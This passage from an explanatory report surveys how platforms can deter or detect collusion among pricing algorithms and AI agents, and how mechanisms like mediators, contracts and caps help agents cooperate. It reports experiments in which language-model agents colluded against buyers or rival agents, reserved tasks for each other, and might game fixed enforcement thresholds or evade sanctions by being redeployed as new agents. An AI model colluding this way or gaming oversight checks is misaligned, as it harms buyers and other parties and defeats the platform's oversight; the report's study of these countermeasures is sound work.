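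By late 2026, the rule had lost much of its support. In September, the northern state of Schleswig-Holstein asked the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, to consider abolishing it. Most participants in a meeting at the economics ministry also favoured abolition, according to the Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026), published in December. In November, the government was preparing a price cap to replace the rule, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Reiche will Autobahntankstellen von Preisdeckel ausnehmen* (2026). The official evaluation will have to separate the rule's effect from those of a temporary fuel tax cut and, if it goes ahead, the price cap.

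### Publishing prices without limiting changes

Two studies, one of Germany's database and one of a similar database in Chile, reach opposite results on the effect of disclosure when stations remain free to change prices at any time.

*Whom to Inform about Prices?*, by Felix Montag, Alina Sagimuldina and Christoph Winter, compares margins in Germany and France before and after the German database opened in 2013. The French government was already publishing prices before then. Disclosure lowered German margins by about 13 per cent. The effect was stronger where local radio stations broadcast the cheapest prices, which suggests that margins fell because drivers used the information.

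Chile's government introduced a petrol price website region by region in 2012. Fernando Luco's *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (2019) compared regions that already had the website with those that did not yet have it. Disclosure raised margins by about 9 per cent on average, and the increase was larger where drivers searched less.

The German result assumes that, without the database, German margins would have moved like French ones. The Chilean result avoids comparing two countries, but it assumes that margins in the early and late regions would otherwise have moved together. Neither assumption, if wrong, would explain why disclosure turned out better for buyers within each country where they used the information more.

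The same data help drivers find a cheap station and help stations notice a rival's price cut. Disclosure makes competition tougher when drivers respond strongly, because a cut then wins many customers. Otherwise, a cut wins few customers and rivals can match it sooner. German stations could already read their neighbours' signs before 2013, so drivers probably had more to learn from the database than stations did. Prices for concrete rose after Denmark published them, which fits the opposite case because discounts had been confidential and sellers had much to learn.

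Germany's experience also suggests that frequent price changes can reduce the benefit to buyers. Prices typically went through one cycle a day when the database opened, and seven or eight by early 2026. Mundt said that some stations changed their prices up to 50 times a day, which made effective comparison almost impossible for consumers, according to dpa-AFX's *Kartellamt begrüßt neue Einmal-täglich-Regel an Tankstellen*. Software that reads the database automatically can keep up with these changes, but drivers complained that the price they had found in an app had already changed when they reached the station.

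Sellers' agents can check public prices every second, so a public feed on an AI platform adds little to what they know. Its effect on competition depends on whether buyers use it. A buyer's agent that can compare offers and pay at once would not suffer from outdated prices as a driver does. For human buyers, the platform could honour for an hour any price it has shown them, even if the seller raises it. This would give buyers the certainty that Austria and Germany wanted without telling sellers when their rivals will raise prices.

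### The rules side by side

No government in these five cases has made stations change prices at random times, so the suggestion that random timing weakens collusion still rests on simulations. None of the cases combines a frequency limit with hidden prices. The effects in the table are measured in different units and against different comparisons, so their sizes do not show which rule works best.

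| Rule | Frequency limited | Common timing | Prices public | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, 2001 | One price a day | Yes, 6 a.m. | All stations | Early effect disputed; margins rose after the chains settled on a weekly jump around 2010 |
| Austria, 2011 | One increase a day; cuts at any time | Increases only, at noon | Cheaper half of stations | No clear effect on average prices; some signs of lower petrol prices |
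| Germany, 2026 | One increase a day; cuts at any time | Increases only, at noon | All stations | Petrol margins up about 6 cents a litre in the first two weeks; diesel unclear |
| Germany, 2013 | No | No | All stations | Margins down about 13 per cent |
| Chile, 2012 | No | No | All stations | Margins up about 9 per cent on average, less where drivers searched more |

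## Penalties, rewards for defection and platform rules

Fines for breaking a rule, such as Germany's noon rule for petrol stations, deter agents only if they expect to pay them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write the condition for deterrence as

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi,$$

where *p* is the probability that the platform detects collusion and acts on it, *S* is the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding.

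Suppose colluding earns each of two sellers an extra 120 a day, and the platform has a 5 per cent chance of catching them on any given day. To offset that gain, the fine must be at least 2,400 each. If the platform checks only once every 30 days, with the same chance of catching them at each check, each seller gains 3,600 between checks and the fine must be at least 72,000. If a daily check also wrongly fines honest sellers 1 per cent of the time, colluding adds only 4 percentage points to the risk of a fine. The minimum fine then rises from 2,400 to 3,000, and each honest seller loses 30 a day on average.

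The condition fails if an owner can replace an agent cheaply. If the owner can abandon a fined agent and register a new one for 50, raising the fine above 50 has no further effect. The expected penalty is at most 2.50 a day, while the gain is 120. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change a sanctioned model's parameters by 1 per cent and deploy it as a new agent with a clean reputation. There is no accepted standard for when a modified model becomes a different agent. A platform can avoid the question by fining the owner, or by taking a deposit before an agent may trade.

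The penalty must also reach the program that makes the decisions. A Q-learning program learns from a fine only if its owner subtracts the fine from the profit the program receives as its reward. A language-model agent needs information about the fine in its prompt.

### Penalising high prices or penalising retaliation

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, simulated two competing platforms run by Q-learning programs. Each platform charged buyers and sellers separate prices. The collusion index averaged about 0.3 across 2,500 simulations that varied how much users benefit from each other's presence. Chica and colleagues then added a penalty to the learning rule. According to Idowu and colleagues, the penalty applies when a platform's price exceeds the market average. The index fell sharply as the penalty grew and approached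 zero when the penalty was large.

This penalty targets high prices, whatever causes them. The programs had a discount factor of only 0.05, so all future periods together counted for about a nineteenth as much as the current one. Threats of punishment can deter very little with a discount factor that low, although Chica and colleagues consider their results consistent with tacit collusion. A price penalty can therefore work where rules against retaliation would not, for example against spontaneous coupling.

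It can also penalize sellers that have done nothing wrong. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) presents a model in which two short-sighted firms choose their algorithms independently and have no way to collude, yet repeatedly reach collusive prices. Fining these firms might help buyers, but it would not punish collusion. A seller with higher costs or a better product may also have good reason to charge more than average.

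The penalty's effect also depends on which average the platform uses. If it averages the sellers' own current prices, two identical sellers that both charge the monopoly price are at the average and pay nothing. The penalty then falls on whichever seller raises its price first, much as FuelWatch made it expensive to lead a price rise. That may be enough to stop programs from learning to collude, but it would do little against sellers that both start at a high price.

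Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, penalise retaliation instead. Their method, CURB, compares how a program behaves after its rival cuts its price with how it behaves otherwise. Suppose program A charges 1.92 in 90 per cent of periods after B holds its price, but in only 20 per cent after B cuts it, and charges 1.47 the rest of the time. The difference between the two patterns, measured as total variation distance, is 0.7. CURB multiplies this distance by a chosen penalty strength and subtracts the result from A's reward. At a strength of 0.2, A loses 0.14 per period, more than the 0.12 it gains by colluding at 1.92.

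CURB also feeds the programs invented experiences in which a price cut goes unpunished. In the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used, the full method reduced the collusion index from 0.88 to 0.003. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly reduced it.

The proof behind CURB covers two players and rules out only collusion that depends on threats. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that a collusive price can also persist without punishment, in which case CURB's penalty does not apply. The penalty would also have little effect on the Gemini and Claude agents, which rarely retaliated.

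CURB could also penalise ordinary competition, such as the fast seller's responses to a rival's price in Brown and MacKay's model. Agents that ration database queries may also need the threat of retaliation to enforce the limits. Sivachandran and Paleja suggest defining defection so that the penalty covers only harmful patterns, but the designer must then know which patterns are harmful. Someone must also make sellers install the method, since it lowers their profits.

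### Paying agents to break ranks

Competition authorities often offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues report that the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. They suggest a similar rule for AI agents, in which the first agent to leave a collusive pattern and hand over its logs escapes punishment and later ones receive a reduced penalty.

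Agents that collude tacitly may have no agreement to confess, but a platform can reward them for cutting prices. Banerjee's *Combating Algorithmic Collusion* (2023) proposes a two-stage rule based on price drops. A minimal rule of this kind, with details invented here for illustration, could work as follows in the two-seller market:

1. Both sellers submit a price, which buyers cannot see yet.
2. Each seller sees the other's price and may lower its own once, without knowing whether the other will do the same.
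3. If only one seller cuts its price, it receives a bonus, which its rival pays. Cuts to below the competitive price of 1.47 earn nothing.

If both sellers submit 1.92, each can gain by cutting its price, and a seller that doesn't cut risks paying the bonus. They therefore either submit 1.47 from the start or both cut to 1.47 in the second stage. Neither seller pays the bonus in either case, because the possibility of a bonus is enough. To set the floor, however, the platform must know the approximate competitive price.

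The bonus must also be large if sellers are patient. Cutting the price earns a seller only 0.03 more in the current period, while returning to competition costs it 0.12 in every later one. With a discount factor of 0.95, those later losses are worth about 2.3 today, so the bonus has to be about 2.2, or ten times a seller's competitive profit.

If the platform pays such a bonus from its own funds, the sellers can take turns claiming it. Both submit 1.92 every time, but A cuts its price in one period and B in the next. Each then earns about 1.35 per period on average, four times the profit from ordinary collusion. If the rival pays the bonus, taking turns earns each seller only about 0.245 per period, still slightly more than the competitive profit of 0.22. The platform can remove this incentive by charging the rival 0.06 more than it pays the seller that cut its price.

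*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also has colluders fund the reward. Its scheme is for agents that share physical tasks, such as robots. Each agent pays an "honesty deposit" when it joins. An agent that reports collusion receives the other colluders' deposits, but only if its report is the first valid one and arrives before the collusion does any damage. The reporter must also put down a second deposit, which it loses if the report proves false. A group whose members took turns reporting each other would make no net gain, because the rewards would come from their own deposits.

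Colluders could respond by demanding a deposit from each other, which a member would lose by reporting. Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the reporter anonymous with a ring signature, which proves that someone in a group signed a message without revealing who. But if only two agents collude, the one that didn't report can easily guess who did.

Liu and colleagues tested the scheme on agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with a payment of 100 per task. Without an honesty deposit, all three always colluded. With the models' randomness set to zero, a deposit of 1,000 was enough to stop Gemini from colluding, while DeepSeek needed 2,000. At the highest randomness tested, a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000 was needed to bring the collusion rate of all three close to zero.

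They then removed parts of the scheme one at a time:

- Without anonymity, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63 to 85 per cent.
- Without a reward for reporting, GPT's rate at a deposit of 500 rose from 53 to 67 per cent. DeepSeek's rate increased again at very high deposits, reaching 53 per cent at 4,000.
- Without the honesty deposit, the rate was 100 per cent for every model.

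These deposits are far smaller than the paper's theorem requires. For the simulation's 1,000 tasks, the theorem requires a deposit of 50,000 if the tasks cost nothing to perform. That requirement is higher than necessary because the theorem compares the reward with everything a colluder earns instead of only the extra income from colluding. The experiments therefore show how these models respond to a description of the scheme but do not confirm the theorem.

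In another set of simulations, valid reports restored the task completion rate to its normal level of 70.5 per cent, but the researchers had assumed that one colluder would report. One form of collusion, in which agents reserved tasks for each other, raised completion to between 71.7 and 73.5 per cent at the expense of the other agents, so a platform that judged collusion only by total output would have missed it.

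The scheme is harder to apply to pricing. The manager checks a report by watching whether the accused agents behave as the report predicts. This works if two robots plan to block a third, but a prediction that two sellers will charge 1.92 tomorrow could come true whether or not they are colluding.

### Visibility for sellers that cut prices

An online platform can reward sellers for cutting prices, without paying them, by showing them to more buyers. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest study such rules in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023). The simplest rule shows buyers only the cheapest sellers.

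Showing only the cheapest seller makes undercutting more profitable, but it also makes a price war more damaging to sellers. In the two-seller market, sellers need a discount factor of about 0.39 to sustain the monopoly price if buyers see both sellers. If buyers see only the cheaper one and equally priced sellers share the exposure, the threshold rises to 0.5. Sellers that reprice daily usually have discount factors far above both thresholds.

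A dynamic version also depends on past prices, so a seller that has cut its price can keep an advantage in later periods, which makes retaliation less effective. Johnson and colleagues find in theory that such rules can greatly help buyers even if sellers are extremely patient and try to collude. Their simulations with Q-learning programs suggest that a platform may need to base visibility on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally to get these benefits.

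Hiding a seller hurts buyers who would have preferred its product. Under the market's demand formula, hiding one of two equally priced sellers hurts buyers as much as raising both prices by 0.17. If the sellers had been charging the monopoly price of 1.92, buyers gain from the rule only if the price falls below 1.75. They end up better off than under ordinary competition with both sellers visible only if it falls below 1.30. Showing only one seller out of ten hurts buyers as much as a price rise of 0.58.

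To test whether such rules have lasting effects, Sivachandran and Paleja trained programs under each rule and then made all sellers visible again. The collusion index was 0.07 after the simple rule and 0.04 after the dynamic one, compared with 0.88 with neither rule. After the simple rule, however, one seller charged 1.45 on average and the other 1.72. The programs did not go straight back to colluding, but the test does not account for the loss of variety while the rule applied.

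A platform can also protect a price cutter's sales. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* tests a system that collects temporary commitments from buyers and offers them to sellers willing to supply at a low enough price. A seller that undercuts the others keeps some of its customers in the price war that follows. Retraining the pricing algorithms under this system lowered average prices from 1.646 to 1.565, closing about 47 per cent of the gap between collusive and competitive prices.

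In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022), Brero, Mibuari and colleagues had the platform learn such a rule instead of writing it by hand. The rule decides which offer appears in the "buy box", the part of a product page that promotes one seller. The platform commits to a rule, the sellers' programs learn how to respond, and the platform improves the rule based on the result. The learned rules prevented collusion in simulations and continued to work well for buyers when sellers had unfamiliar costs or behaved differently. A real platform would need a good simulation of its sellers, which is difficult if they can switch to a new model overnight.

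Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues define collusion more generally in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), covering a broad class of games in which agents see only part of what is happening. They report theoretical and experimental support for three ways of changing the game to reduce collusion. A general definition could help with agents that don't set prices, such as the robots that Liu and colleagues studied.

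### Enforced rules and written prohibitions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared enforced rules with a written ban on collusion. They used a market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, in which two firms choose how much of two goods to produce. Each firm can make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival, and they can collude if each leaves one good mostly to the other.

The rules are a public graph of the states a firm can be in and what moves it from one to another. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and finally suspended. It can return to active by waiting or by changing its behaviour. A program without a language model checks the firms' output each round and applies the rules. Fines start at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rise to 75 and then 100 per cent for repeated violations. Each round, the firms also receive a notice that describes their status,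 what the program monitors and how to return to active.

The experiment tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the other two. Each of the three conditions had 90 runs. A score from 0 to 4 measured the severity of collusion by how much each firm specialised in one good and how far one firm dominated each market, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

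| | No rules | Written ban only | Enforced graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Mean severity, GPT-5 Mini pair | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Mean severity, Grok-4 Fast pair | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Collusion was less severe under the enforced graph in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect overall, and the GPT-5 Mini pair colluded more with it than without it. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment, by contrast, an instruction to avoid collusion brought GPT-5 Mini's prices down almost to cost. The results may differ because keeping prices high is easier to recognise as collusion than concentrating on the good a firm makes more cheaply.

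The same measures of specialisation and market dominance determined severity and triggered the sanctions. A firm could therefore lower its score by producing a little more of the other good, even if buyers gained almost nothing. Lower profits are some independent evidence that collusion fell, but fines account for part of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

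The scores also have to allow for legitimate specialisation. With the costs and demand of the original experiment, competing firms would make about 47 units of their cheaper good and 27 of the other. A firm reaches the severe level on specialisation alone if it makes more than about five times as much of one good as of the other.

The threat of sanctions alone was rarely enough. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. If the deterrence condition had held and the firms had understood it from the start, there would have been little to punish. The firms may have needed to be fined before they changed their behaviour, or they may have followed the advice in the notices. The main comparison cannot separate these effects, because only the firms under the enforced graph received fines or notices.

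### A test that sellers have to pass

Sanctions need a standard of proof that does not depend on finding an agreement. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a statistical test that can be applied to each seller's own data. A seller fails if it could have earned noticeably more by replacing one of the prices it used with another, given what its rivals charged at the time, and otherwise passes, even if its prices were high.

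Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market have a unit cost of 1 and charge 1.92. Each earns 0.34 per period but could have earned 0.41 by charging about 1.66 while its rival stayed at 1.92. If this continues for long enough, both fail the test. The auditor does not need to know whether fear of a price war, spontaneous coupling or a bad estimate kept them from cutting their prices. The auditor also applies the test to each seller separately, which avoids some of the difficulty of deciding which agent caused a collusive outcome.

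A seller's program has to try other prices occasionally and record the results to show what those prices would have earned. Hartline and colleagues argue that a good pricing algorithm can do this with little loss of profit. Sellers can also pass the test while using information they have in common. For example, hotels that all charge more on busy weekdays can pass because each is responding to demand.

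A seller can pass the test by claiming higher costs than it has. If its unit cost were about 1.53 instead of 1, charging 1.92 would be its best response to a rival charging the same price. The auditor can reject this claim only if a cost of 1.53 is implausible. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. Hartline and colleagues accept both loopholes because a regulator cannot know what a seller privately believes, and they compare this with the way courts look for an explicit agreement.

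The test also allows high prices that result from differences in speed. In Brown and MacKay's model, the fast seller passes because it always chooses its most profitable reply. The slow seller may fail because, given the fast seller's price of 1.25, it could have earned slightly more by charging 1.125 instead of 1.50. Yet 1.50 was its best choice once it accounted for the fast seller's reaction. Any fine would therefore fall only on the seller with the slower technology.

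A platform that supplies pricing software can get some of the missing information on costs, because sellers have to enter their costs for the software to work. Hartline and colleagues suggest requiring each seller's prices to be competitive for the costs it reports. A seller that exaggerated its costs to pass this test would get price recommendations based on the wrong figure, which would lower its profit whenever its rivals compete.

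## Mechanisms that help agents cooperate

A platform has good reason to make coordination difficult for competing sellers, but to make it easier for agents that share a database, queue for the same servers or each build part of one product. If those agents fail to coordinate, everyone who depends on them loses. Several mechanisms can help them, although most would also help a cartel.

### Private recommendations

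Suppose two agents, A and B, run jobs on the same server, and each can throttle its job or run it at full speed. If both run at full speed, the server crashes and neither gets anything done. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B throttles | B runs at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A throttles** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A runs at full speed** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game chicken. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's best choice depends on what the other does, and each would prefer that the other throttle. If nothing determines which one does, they may end up in the mixed equilibrium, where each throttles with probability 2/3. Each then earns 4.67 on average, and the server crashes one time in nine.

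The platform can do better by acting as a mediator. It draws one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each agent only its own part. Both agents then want to obey:

- An agent that hears "full speed" knows that the other has heard "throttle". It earns 7 by obeying and would earn 6 by throttling.
- An agent that hears "throttle" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either message. It earns 4 on average by obeying and would earn 3.5 by running at full speed.

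Each agent earns 5 on average, and the server never crashes. This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The payoffs come from Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), which also gives the general condition. Let *p*ⱼₖ be the probability that the mediator recommends action *j* to A and *k* to B, and *h*ⱼₖ A's payoff if both obey. Then A has no reason to replace *j* with another action *q* if

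$$\sum_k p_{jk}\,(h_{jk} - h_{qk}) \ge 0,$$

and the same must hold for every recommendation to either agent.

The scheme works only if the recommendations stay private. If the platform announced the whole draw, an agent that saw "both throttle" would run at full speed and earn 7 instead of 6. The agents would therefore not follow that recommendation, and a public draw could only choose among the game's ordinary equilibria. If the draw treated the agents alike, each would earn at most 4.67.

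If A can read B's messages but B can't read A's, A runs at full speed whenever B is told to "throttle". A's average rises to 5.33 and B's falls to 3.67, but B still does best to obey, because running at full speed too would cause a crash.

The platform can recommend "both throttle" more often, but only up to half the time, with a quarter for each of the other two outcomes. Each agent then averages 5.25. Beyond that limit, an agent told to throttle is confident enough that the other was told the same that it runs at full speed instead. Within the limit, it throttles because it doesn't know how much it would gain by running at full speed, much as sellers hold back when the pricing intermediary hides strong demand from them.

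Recommendations cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, as Aumann points out, because a player gains by defecting no matter what it believes the other will do. They suit congestion problems, where agents mainly need to avoid choosing the same thing. Getting agents to ration database queries requires a mechanism that changes what an agent gains by taking more than its share.

### Mediators, contracts and conditional programs

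In the database game, two agents earn 10 each if both hold back and 4 each if both grab. If only one grabs, it earns 16 and the other earns 0. Three kinds of commitment can make holding back worthwhile even if the agents meet only once.

A mediator can act for the agents instead of advising them. Suppose it announces that it will hold back for both agents if both delegate to it, and will grab for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A earns 10 by delegating and only 4 by grabbing. If B doesn't delegate, A earns the same either way. Delegating is therefore never worse than grabbing, and neither agent has to trust the other.

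The agents must give the mediator the power to act for them and trust it to keep to its announced plan. They can also choose not to use it, and if each expects the other to grab without delegating, neither gains by delegating alone. In a larger group of, say, 50 agents, a mediator that holds back only if all of them delegate can fail because of one unreliable agent, but one that tolerates absentees gives every agent a reason not to delegate.

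A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose the agents agree that if only one of them grabs, it must pay the other 7. An agent whose partner holds back then earns 9 by grabbing and 10 by holding back. If the partner grabs, the agent earns 4 by grabbing too and 7 by holding back. Holding back is therefore best whatever the partner does, and any payment above 6 has this effect.

Both agents must accept the contract before it takes effect. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite Jackson and Wilkie's result that promises of payment that each player makes on its own do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They also note that contracts can divide the gains very unequally and that some things of value cannot be transferred. Someone must also identify the agent that grabbed, then collect the payment, which is difficult if the log doesn't record which agent made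 each query.

Whether anyone can install a mediator or enforce a contract depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can install a mediator itself. Several organisations have to agree on one, and in an open environment there may be no one to enforce a contract.

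Conditional programs need less enforcement. Each owner submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz named this arrangement program equilibrium in 2004. The simplest cooperative program holds back if the other program is identical to itself and grabs otherwise. An owner who switches to a program that grabs gets 4 instead of 10, because the other program then grabs too. But an extra space in one copy makes both programs grab.

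A sturdier version runs the other program to see what it would do and copies the answer. Two such programs would simulate each other for ever, so each holds back unconditionally with a small probability ε, which ends the chain. With ε at 0.05, the chain is 20 runs long on average. Two such programs always hold back, while a program that always grabs against one of them averages

$$0.05 \times 16 + 0.95 \times 4 = 4.6.$$

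With these payoffs, no other program can gain against it either as long as ε is at most 0.4.

An owner could submit one program and run another, so the platform has to run the programs itself. A language model's code reveals little about its behaviour, and a simulated run may differ from the real one because the model's output is partly random. Sellers could also use conditional programs to keep prices high, much as algorithms that read each other's prices do in Lamba and Zhuk's model.

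All these mechanisms make cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators and contracts can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an ordinary equilibrium, and that repetition and reputation can do the same if the game is likely enough to continue. They add that everyone defecting remains an equilibrium.

### Caps on a shared resource

A usage cap limits how much an agent may take, not how often it may act. It doesn't rely on agents being patient, trusting each other or having good information about each other, because they can't take more than the cap allows.

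*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, an early test of language models that share a resource. In its fishery, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes from a full lake, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, but if each takes 20, no fish are left.

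Most of the models overfished, and all but the strongest failed to sustain their shared resource. The highest survival rate was below 54 per cent. The agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when the prompt led them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Limiting communication to prevent collusion could therefore make agents worse at sustaining the resources they share.

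With a cap of 10 tonnes each, the lake would stay full even if all five agents always took the maximum. But a fixed cap is vulnerable to shocks. If disease cuts the stock to 60 tonnes, five agents that take 10 each leave only 10, which grow to 20, and the next catch empties the lake. A cap of 10 per cent of the current stock each would hold it at 60, and a cap of 8 per cent each would let it grow by a fifth each month.

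The platform therefore has to know both the stock and how quickly it recovers, which is easier for a server's capacity than for a fishery. It also has to apply the cap to owners instead of agents, since an owner could otherwise get a larger allowance by registering more agents. Equal caps waste capacity if some agents need much more than others, but the platform can reduce this waste by letting owners trade their allowances.

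A cap on how much competing sellers may sell is much more dangerous, because it enforces for them the kind of production quota that the lysine cartel had to enforce itself.

### Fast reactions and cooperation

The laboratory evidence on speed suggests that rate limits can reduce cooperation if agents see each other's actions exactly. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had pairs of students play prisoner's dilemmas that each lasted 60 seconds. Holding back together earned 10, and holding back alone earned 0. The researchers varied the payoffs for grabbing and how often players could act:

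- In continuous time, players could switch at any moment and saw the other's choice almost immediately.
- In the eight-step version, a player's choice counted only at the end of each 7.5-second step, when the other player also saw it.
- In the one-shot version, only the choice at the end of the minute counted.

Each player met a new partner every minute, for 32 rounds. The table shows the median share of time from round 13 onwards in which both players held back.

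| Payoff for grabbing alone | Payoff if both grab | Continuous | Eight steps | One shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All four games | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

In further sessions with two to 60 steps, cooperation rose almost linearly as the steps became shorter. With one-second steps, it came close to its level in continuous time.

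Everyone knew when each game would end, so the usual backward reasoning predicts no cooperation. Friedman and Oprea explain the result by how little a player risks by cooperating until the other stops. In the database game, a player that waits too long loses at most 10 points multiplied by the share of the game it takes to react: the 4 it would have earned if both grabbed, plus the extra 6 from grabbing first. The students typically reacted in about 0.6 seconds, or 1 per cent of the game, so they risked about 0.1 on a payoff of 10. With eight steps, reacting takes an eighth of the game and the loss is 1.25. Players who overlook losses of a tenth of a point can therefore cooperate almost to the end when they can react that quickly.

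They also recovered quickly from lapses. When one player stopped cooperating before the last ten seconds, the pair eventually resumed cooperation in 85 per cent of cases, and the player who had stopped was usually the first to return to it.

If this explanation is right, the harm from a rate limit depends on how long the agents deal with each other. One move every 7.5 seconds is slow for agents that interact for a minute but very fast for agents that interact for a month. A rate limit would therefore do more harm on a platform where agents meet for a short joint task than on one where they share a database all year.

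In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) tested whether knowing when a game will end affects cooperation. The 240 participants, mostly students in Bologna, could switch between cooperating and defecting every 0.16 seconds. Each played 23 games, always with a new partner. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, while others ended at random after an average of 20 or 60 seconds. The table shows the median share of time participants spent cooperating, with the mean in brackets.

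| Length of game | Known end | Random end |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 84% (66%) | 85% (67%) |
| 20 seconds | 79% (63%) | 47% (52%) |

Earlier experiments with slower games, played in separate rounds, usually found that a random end helped cooperation. In this study, a random end made no difference in long games and reduced cooperation in short ones. When participants knew when the game would end, they learned to cooperate for longer. In the 60-second games, cooperation broke down about 18 seconds before the end in the first six games and 7 seconds before it in the last five.

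Bigoni and colleagues attribute the low figure to learning. Some games with a random end finish within a few seconds, before a cooperator can respond to a partner who defects. Defection then seems profitable, and participants take longer to abandon it. An extra treatment, which used the same mix of lengths but announced each one in advance, showed that the unpredictable end slowed learning more than the variation in length did.

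The arithmetic of fast reactions applies to any agent that responds quickly to others, so part of these results should carry over to AI agents. The explanation based on learning may fit a program that learns from its own rewards even better than it fits people. But the participants saw each other's choices without error, and faster moves can make cooperation harder when monitoring is noisy. An agent built on a language model may also need several seconds to respond, so removing a platform's rate limit would not make it react instantly.

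Language models also respond differently from people to the prospect of future rounds. When Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma from 70 to 90 per cent, the models' cooperation with a fixed partner hardly changed. Several models defected in the first round of other repeated games. By contrast, 95 per cent of the student pairs that did not start in mutual cooperation reached it, typically within three seconds.

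Fast reactions also help sellers. Friedman and Oprea describe a computerised system that let airlines change fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. According to the US Justice Department, the system helped airlines keep prices high, costing consumers up to $2 billion.

### Rules that learn

A designer who doesn't know the right payment for a contract can let a program find it. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) adds a planning agent to games between two learning programs. The planner observes their actions and gives each program extra rewards or punishments. It predicts how these would change the programs' next learning step and adjusts them in the direction that raises the programs' total payoff from the game itself.

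The programs learned to cooperate in games where they would otherwise have mostly learned to defect. In some games, cooperation continued after the researchers switched the planner off. In others, the payments had to continue, but the amount needed fell over time. This difference makes sense in theory, because if mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, the planner only has to lead the programs to it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each program would go back to defecting once the payments stopped.

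The method depends on predicting how the agents learn. That is feasible for small programs with a known learning rule, but not for a language model whose owner can change its prompt at any time. A planner designed to raise the agents' total payoff would also help two sellers reach the monopoly price, so its goal has to include the buyers' interests, as in the learned "buy box" rules of Brero and colleagues.

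Later work has used language models as the planner. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose income tax schedules for up to 100 simulated workers, also run by language models, and revise them based on the results. They report higher total welfare than under a standard formula for optimal taxes. The workers were choosing how much to work, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such a planner could make agents cooperate.

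### Which mechanisms work for language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on the same models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They instructed each model to maximise its own points.

The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a common pot. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name an amount from 2 to 5 dollars. Both receive the lower amount, and the player who named the higher amount then gives 2 dollars to the other.

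Under repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but players could see a partner's recent record and, in a fuller version, the records of that partner's earlier partners. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, the players voted, and the winning design applied.

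The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common, as they might if owners switched to whichever model performs best.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
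| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

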